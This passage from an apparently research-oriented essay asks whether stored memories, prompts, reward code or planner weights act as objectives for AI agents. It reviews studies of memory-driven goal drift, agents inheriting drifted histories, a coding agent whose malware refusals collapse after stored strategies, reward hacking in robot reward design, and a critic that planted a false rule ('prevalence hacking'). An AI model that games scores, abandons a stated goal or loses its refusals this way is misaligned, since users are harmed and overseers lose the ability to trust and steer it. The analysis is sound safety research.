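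Copying is common. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents whose memories contained past requests and outputs but no ratings. The more a new request resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. A driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases with a fixed set of good examples, but in only 32.5% when it also stored all its own attempts. When it stored only attempts that matched the correct answer closely enough, it succeeded in 50.9%. The service memory could lead to the same copying, because one of its records is a refund for a customer who had asked about the *return* policy.

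But ratings do have an effect of their own. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models memories that mixed correct and misleading advice on subjects such as health and money. The models answered three rounds of questions, and each answer was added to the memory. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution. The average share of unsafe answers started at 76.2% in both versions. By the third round, it was 75.2% without the feedback and 85.5% with it.

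Much of the harm came from the misleading advice itself. Before any feedback arrived, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3% of the first-round questions without a memory and 67.0% with a memory. The later increase shows that the agents respond to approval and don't blindly copy whatever is in the memory, but an agent that copies approved actions would respond the same way.

In a similar gunshot case, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended calling the emergency services and explained that the low ratings for such advice probably came from users whose problems were less serious. It treated the ratings as evidence about past conversations and put the user's safety first. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes activate a model's safety training more strongly, which would explain why finance produced the fewest harmful responses and service the most.

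*ANCHOR* (2026), which reuses the four scenarios to test other agents, describes the behavior as both "memory-driven goal drift" and the reuse of shortcuts. These are different diagnoses, and the existing test can't distinguish between them.

### An experiment that would separate them

A changed-means test could separate the two explanations by keeping the stored refunds and their ratings but changing the situation so that refunds no longer please customers. An agent that stops giving refunds might just fall back on ordinary good service, so the test also needs a new route to high ratings that the agent would not normally take.

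The experimenter could add "send a voucher" to the available actions and put this notice in the prompt:

> Since Monday, criminals have been using surprise refunds to steal card details. Customers who receive one are now alarmed, but they are delighted by surprise vouchers.

The notice contains no ratings, so the agent has to infer how customers will rate each action. Suppose a customer asks about the exchange policy. If the agent gives a refund, this suggests that it is repeating an action it remembers being rated well. If it gives a voucher, this suggests that it is pursuing ratings. Explaining the policy suggests neither. The evaluator stays off, as in any changed-means test.

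The fixed prompt already defines success as a score of 90 or more, so an agent that pursues ratings may be doing so because the developer told it to. In that case the objective is in $c$, and the memory only supplies information about how to reach it. To check this, the experimenter would run the test with and without the definition of success, and with and without the memory. The memory's headings repeat the definition, so removing the definition would also mean removing the headings and leaving only the bare ratings.

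| Prompt contains the notice and… | Pursues ratings because of the definition | Pursues ratings because of the memory | Copies well-rated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and memory | Voucher | Voucher | Refund |
| Memory only | Explanation | Voucher | Refund |
| Definition only | Voucher | Explanation | Explanation |
| Neither | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. The "neither" row also tests the notice. If the agent sends vouchers even there, it is probably responding to the word "delighted", and the experimenter needs a different notice. Asking the agent afterwards which action customers would now rate highest would also help. If it doesn't know, the experimenter can't infer anything about its aims from its choice of a refund.

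An agent that copies stored actions should also give fewer refunds when the new request has little in common with the stored ones. The resemblance should matter less to an agent that pursues ratings, as long as it expects a refund to please this customer too.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The first pattern is probably the most likely result for the strongest models, since they follow stated instructions well and the prompt states a target. The memory would then have a large effect on behavior without being the source of the objective. The second pattern would be much better evidence that stored text can give an agent a new objective, because nobody would have told the agent to value ratings.

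### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues report another effect of memory that is easy to confuse with the refunds. They let SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through 50 software problems three times and store the strategies it had learned. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave the underlying model 160 requests to write malicious software, first without the stored strategies and then with them in the prompt:

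| | Without strategies | With strategies | With strategies and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attack | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat the strategies as references, and it didn't reduce the number of software problems solved. When the agent had the strategies but no warning, a quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks, which means the model often tried to help but produced something that didn't work.

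This is a serious loss of safety, but it isn't evidence of a learned objective. The score rewarded solutions to ordinary software problems, and writing malware did nothing to raise it, so the agent had not found a new way to increase its score. The change is a side effect of practising on tasks that didn't require caution.

The cause could be the strategies themselves or the way the prompt introduces them. Without the strategies, the prompt was one sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. With them, it also contained repeated advice to learn from "previous successful" tasks, which may have made the model more likely to complete the next task, whatever it was. A control prompt with the same introduction but irrelevant strategies would help separate the two explanations.

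*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar side effect in simulated households. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, but harmful requests soon succeeded more often. None of the models regained its original level of safety, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

### When past actions override a written goal

In the refund cases, the memory gives the agent a way to reach a goal already stated in the prompt. Other experiments give the agent one goal in the prompt and a history of actions that serve a conflicting one.

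Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation in which an agent manages a fund. Its instructions are either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, and no stock serves both goals. The agent also receives news stories and emails that favor the other goal. In some runs, it first has to pursue that other goal temporarily and then switch back. Most of the 2024 models they tested had trouble switching back, and the trouble increased the longer the models had pursued the temporary goal.

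The researchers then replaced parts of the history to find out why. Filling the same space with a single repeated word caused much less drift, so the distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. Replacing the agent's past actions with random strings did cause drift, and more strings caused more drift. This suggests that the agents continue whatever pattern they find in their own past behavior, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

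Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the strongest version of this experiment. They measured drift as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the stated goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. When the agent has invested everything, drift is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks.

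Over 30 steps with a profit goal, newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift, despite emails urging them to protect the environment. Menon and colleagues then gave them the history of GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps, still with instructions to pursue profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to stray from that goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. For most models, results varied widely across the ten runs of each experiment.

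The inherited history resembles a rated memory because the simulation sends messages of praise once an agent starts to drift. But even a history without such praise can override a new instruction.

In another test by Menon and colleagues, each model continued from its own history. It had pursued profit for 15 steps, as instructed, despite messages arguing against profit, so the history contained no praise for drifting from the goal. The experimenters then rewrote the original instruction to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the version of Claude that reasons before it acts did so in most runs.

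The available stocks changed from quarter to quarter, so the models that didn't switch had to keep picking out the profitable ones rather than just repeat old purchases. These agents had apparently learned a criterion for choosing among new options from their histories, which comes closer to passing the ranking test than anything in the refund experiments. They could still have only a simple habit of buying whatever looks profitable, and a changed-means test would be needed to distinguish that habit from an objective.

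The effect also depends on the task. When agents had to prioritize patients in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from an inherited history, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably under the same kind of pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that prioritizing patients is less ambiguous than running a fund. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also identifies accumulated context as one possible cause of drift in programming tasks, along with outside pressure and the model's existing values.

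The old goal may also have remained in the agent's messages. An agent that trades for profit is likely to mention profit, and its messages stayed in the history after the instruction changed. Deleting every such mention while keeping the trades would show whether a record of actions is enough to preserve a goal.

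## Text that another optimizer or judge uses as its objective

It is hard to tell whether a trading agent compares stocks by profit or has just learned to buy profitable ones, because any comparison happens inside the model. Some systems make the comparison explicit by having a separate program or model rank options by a stored text. A loop rewrites that text whenever the result scores poorly on a fixed metric.

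### An inner and an outer process

Let $w$ be the text and $x$ an option that the inner process can choose, such as the settings of a machine. The text defines a cost $C(x; w)$, and the inner process looks for the option with the lowest cost:

$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_x C(x; w)$$

The outer loop applies a fixed loss $L$ to that option and looks for the text that leads to the best result:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w L\big(x^*(w)\big)$$

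The inner process uses $w$ as its objective, while the outer loop tunes $w$ as a parameter, like any prompt. The loss depends only on the option the inner process picks, so $C$ and $L$ can be very different functions as long as minimizing $C$ leads to a low $L$.

### A radiotherapy planner

Radiotherapy uses beams of radiation to kill a tumour, and the beams also harm healthy organs nearby. A numerical optimizer chooses the beam intensities by minimizing a cost that balances these effects. Human planners set the weights in that cost by trial and error, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to do this job for prostate cancer. GPT-4o rewrote a string that lists a weight for the target (the tumour plus a safety margin), the bladder, the rectum, the heads of the thigh bones and the rest of the body. A planning program called matRad then minimized

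$$C(x; w) = \sum_{t} w_t\big([Kx]_t - d_t\big)^2 + \sum_{s} w_s \max\big(0,\,[Kx]_s - d_s\big)^2$$

Here $x$ contains the beam intensities, and $K$ converts them into doses. The first sum penalizes any departure from the desired dose $d_t$ in the target, and the second penalizes doses above $d_s$ in healthy tissue. The desired doses were 70.2 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) for the target, 0 for the bladder and rectum, and 30 elsewhere. People chose these doses and the form of the objective function, and the loop changed only the weights.

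The outer loss was a language model with a fixed instruction to act as an impartial radiation oncologist. It compared a table of doses with the clinical protocols and listed any violations. The loop stopped when no violations remained or after ten rounds.

All the weights started at 100. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' example, radiation was spilling outside the target, and the criticism recommended a higher target weight. The next plan had a more even and better confined dose, but the bladder and rectum now had less relative weight, and the planner didn't protect them enough. The next criticism recommended raising their weights slightly, which improved their protection.

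An invented patient with a single beam shows how this works. A beam of intensity $x$ gives the tumour $x$ gray and the rectum half as much. The clinical goals are at least 62 gray for the tumour and at most 32 for the rectum. With desired doses of 70 and 0, the cost and its minimum are

$$C(x; w) = w_T(x - 70)^2 + w_R\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2, \qquad x^*(w) = \frac{70\,w_T}{w_T + w_R/4}$$

| Weights (tumour, rectum) | Tumour dose | Rectum dose | Outer verdict |
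|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 56.0 | 28.0 | Tumour dose too low |
| 300, 100 | 64.6 | 32.3 | Rectum dose too high |
| 300, 150 | 62.2 | 31.1 | Both goals met |

The limits of 62 and 32 affect the beam only through the weights, because they don't appear in the cost function. They don't fully determine the weights, since any tumour weight between about 1.94 and 2.67 times the rectum weight meets both limits.

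For five real patients, the TextGrad plans exceeded the prescribed target dose by 0.51 gray on average, compared with 1.97 for the clinicians' plans. The mean dose fell from 23.9 to 17.2 gray in the rectum and from 22.4 to 20.9 in the bladder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report that the minimum dose received by 95% of the target exactly matched the prescription, but matRad had to meet this constraint, so the match can't be credited to the weights. The optimizer model had three clinicians' plans, with their weights, as examples, and nobody treated a patient with the new plans.

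A larger study, *Local large language model‐guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning* (Nusrat, Luo and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. Llama 3.1 tuned the weights for 17 prostate patients over ten rounds, while ordinary code checked the protocol. The most elaborate version covered the target about as well as the clinicians' plans and spared the penile bulb more. The clinicians' plans did significantly better on some measures for the rectum and bladder. For example, 63.2% of the rectum received at least 20 gray in the clinicians' plans, compared with 72.0% in the model's.

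Nusrat and colleagues attribute part of this gap to limits on what the model could change. Human planners often add artificial structures, such as rings around the target, to control how quickly the dose falls off. The model could only reweight objectives that people had already defined, so its text could not include some of the clinicians' aims.

### Reward code for robots

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns numbers to a robot's behavior, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. Rewarding only success often fails, because a robot that never succeeds by accident has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore write rewards that also give credit for progress. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 writes this code:

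1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy with each one.
3. A fixed task measure, such as the success rate, scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its components changed during training, and writes 16 new ones.

The loop runs for five iterations. In the two-level formula, the reward code is $w$, the trained policy is $x^*(w)$, and the task measure replaces $L$, except that higher values are better. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object. The reward is 0.5 times a term for the right orientation, plus 0.3 times a term for keeping the fingers close, minus 0.2 times a penalty related to spinning speed.

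Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones for the same task, and a few that correlated negatively worked much better than the human-written ones. Very different objectives can therefore do well on the same outer score.

The outer score is still essential for choosing among the candidate reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows a Eureka iteration in which a robot arm had to press a button. All eight reward functions passed the initial checks, but the policies they produced ranged from 0% to 89% success.

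The same paper compares six published methods of this kind and tests 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Two simple new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, came first and second overall. Further iterations brought diminishing returns, probably because most rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. Much of the search therefore resembles tuning the radiotherapy weights.

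A reward can also do well on the outer score and still produce behavior that doesn't match the instructions. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to stand behind a package and gently push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package there, which counted as success. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to watch videos of the robot, rate each subtask and explain what went wrong. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's, with similar success rates.

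Another model, GPT-4.1, also used video to rate how well the policies followed the instructions, so the evaluation resembles the signal that RDA optimizes. Lee and colleagues assume a fixed score in their formal definition, but the loop also revises the list of subtasks that GPT-5 rates, and only the instruction that the list is based on stays the same.

A better method for writing rewards does not fix a flawed outer score. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

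Ma and colleagues also replaced the automatic feedback with written comments from people to teach a humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the new gait, which was slower but more stable. This is similar to a changed-score test, and the reward code followed the new standard. But the comments also described the desired corrections, so GPT-4 didn't have to infer them from a score.

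### A critic with learned instructions

A language model can also replace the cost function. In some experiments, Melcer and colleagues had a critic grade the generator, the model that answers the questions. The critic had no access to the answer key. A second loop compared the critic's evaluations with the key and rewrote the critic's instructions to make those evaluations more accurate.

The second loop rewards the critic for being right about existing answers, while the two-level formula would reward it for improving the generator's future answers. The liar puzzles show how much these two rewards can differ.

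The false rule described in the TextGrad section, that every puzzle has a definite solution, came from one of these runs. Melcer and colleagues traced it back to a single batch:

1. The generator answered "unknown" throughout.
2. One puzzle asked whether Raymond, Murphy and Sima tell the truth. The critic gave the answer 0 points out of 100 and asserted that all three do. In fact, the puzzle leaves one of them undetermined.
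3. The model that criticized the answers generalized from this and wrote that the puzzles "are designed to have definitive answers".
4. The advice on the prompt repeated the claim, and the optimizer model copied it into the generator's instructions.
5. Two rewrites later, the prompt claimed that the puzzles "ALWAYS" have definite answers and treated any temptation to answer "unknown" as a sign to dig deeper.

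The critic correctly rejected the answer, since "unknown" was wrong for some of the three people, but its explanation was false. Checking only the grade would not have revealed the false explanation.

The false rule still raised the generator's accuracy, because "unknown" is rarely correct in this set. Melcer and colleagues call this *prevalence hacking*. When the feedback came directly from the answer key, the loop also received cases where "unknown" was correct. The prompts then usually contained softer advice to try several approaches first, which was more truthful, but the generator often gave up early and scored lower.

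Learned critics weren't better in general. On the liar puzzles, without a validation check, a critic that graded from 0 to 100 led to significantly worse prompts than direct feedback did. With the check, the critic seemed to produce better prompts, but the difference wasn't quite significant. The two methods didn't differ significantly on the other two tasks. Wrong labels did no significant harm here either, so it's doubtful how much of the critic's standard came from the outer score.

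### A judge with four criteria

The radiotherapy planner combines several aims by adding up weighted penalties, but written instructions are harder to combine. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) used a version of TextGrad to improve the instructions of a judge that rates summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In each round, a model compared the judge's ratings with those of human experts and criticized the differences. Half of the settings kept new instructions only if the judge's average error on a separate set of summaries didn't rise, and the other half kept every rewrite. Darshan and Divekar measured the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

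The starting instruction for each criterion was just "Rate from 1 to 5". A small Qwen3 model acted as the judge, and a much larger one wrote the criticism and the new instructions.

| Judge's instructions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Starting instructions, all four criteria in one prompt | 0.284 |
| Optimized separately, one prompt per criterion | 0.305 |
| Best separate instructions, combined in one prompt | 0.220 |

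Instructions that worked well separately did worse than the starting instructions when the judge had to apply them together. Length may be part of the reason. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about four. Darshan and Divekar suspect that the longer text drew most of the judge's attention, but they didn't test this by equalizing the lengths.

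The optimizer model's advice also became vaguer when it criticized all four criteria in a single request. Another model rated how specifically the advice addressed one criterion, and the average rating fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Across joint and separate optimization of the criteria, six of the ten settings never beat their starting prompt, even though the comparison used the best result from any step.

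These failures depend heavily on the models. With DeepSeek v4, every setting improved. Joint optimization raised the correlation from about 0.38 to between 0.41 and 0.43, slightly above the 0.403 that separate optimization reached. Separate optimization gained more because it started from 0.287. Each figure averages three runs, so the small differences between settings are not very informative.

### The ranking and changed-means tests

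The planner's weights pass the ranking test because matRad compares beam settings by the cost that the weights define. They also pass the changed-means test. Suppose the invented patient gains tissue that absorbs a fifth of the beam. The old intensity of 62.2 now gives the tumour only 49.8 gray. If the planner runs again with the same weights, it raises the intensity to 77.8, and both doses return to their earlier values. No doctor or language model has to change the text. A stored instruction to "use intensity 62.2" would fail this test because it would keep the intensity at 62.2.

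Only the outer loop has to be off during this test. The inner process can stay on, because it is part of the system that uses the objective. After the clinical goals are removed, the planner keeps minimizing the cost given by its last weights, even if those weights produce a bad plan.

Ma and colleagues ran an experiment on a robot hand that comes close to a changed-means test for reward code. Eureka wrote a reward for turning a pen to random orientations, and reinforcement learning trained a policy with it. That policy couldn't complete a single cycle when the hand had to spin the pen through a sequence of orientations. After further training with the same reward, the hand spun the pen many times in a row, so the reward code led to new behavior where the stored policy had failed. But training from scratch on the spinning task with this reward failed, so a good objective helps little if the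 optimizer can't find behavior that satisfies it.

Once training ends, the robot no longer uses the reward code. Its policy is then like the frozen policies that Kenton and colleagues generally don't count as agents, even if the code worked well as an objective during training.

| Stored text | What ranks options by it | Can it lead to new means? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy weights | The numerical planner | Yes, whenever the planner runs again |
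| Reward code | Reinforcement learning | Yes, while training continues |
| Critic's instructions | The critic, when it grades answers | Perhaps, if the generator's prompt can still change |
| Summary judge's instructions | The judge | Not alone, because nothing searches for better summaries |
| The rule against "unknown" | Nothing visible | Probably not |

The summary judge passes the ranking test, but it doesn't act on its rankings. If another model rewrote summaries to earn higher ratings, the judge's instructions would become that model's objective. Even if the judge agrees with experts on existing summaries, the rewritten ones might not be better, because the model could find features that the judge overrates. Wahi's system did this when it filled its explanations with terms that a judge scored highly.

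The rule against "unknown" is in the generator's prompt, where it works as a policy. If most answers in a set of puzzles really were undetermined, the rule would presumably still push the generator toward definite answers. The critic might grade those answers down and prompt a revision, but nothing in the rule itself would make the generator stop giving them.

### Is the text only a means to the outer score?

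The text $w$ can be a real objective even though the outer loop keeps it only because it serves $L$ and rewrites it whenever the results are poor. Objectives that a network learns in its weights are also kept only because they serve the training objective. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, the doors are red during training. Seeking red things therefore earns the reward for reaching doors, and training favours an agent that does this. The agent still goes for red objects when the doors are blue.

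When the two criteria disagree, the inner process's choice shows which one it is optimizing. In the radiotherapy example, the planner chose a plan that exposed the bladder and rectum to too much radiation, because that plan had the lowest cost under the current weights. The plan did poorly on the clinical goals, but those goals had no influence on the planner until the loop changed the weights. Until then, the planner was minimizing $C$ even though this made $L$ worse, regardless of where $w$ came from.

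A better reason to hesitate over the comparison is that people built the optimizer in both systems. Engineers designed matRad to minimize an objective function with adjustable weights, so the feedback only had to supply five numbers. Eureka's feedback shaped a whole reward function, but not the reinforcement learning algorithm that uses it. In the case that concerns Hubinger and colleagues, training produces both the objective and the search that pursues it. The planner and Eureka therefore show that text revised through feedback can serve as an objective, but not that revising text can turn a system without goals into one that pursues them.

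That difference may matter less when a capable language model reads the text. Such a model can already look for ways to meet a criterion in its prompt, so a loop that wrote a suitable criterion into the prompt might not need a separate optimizer.
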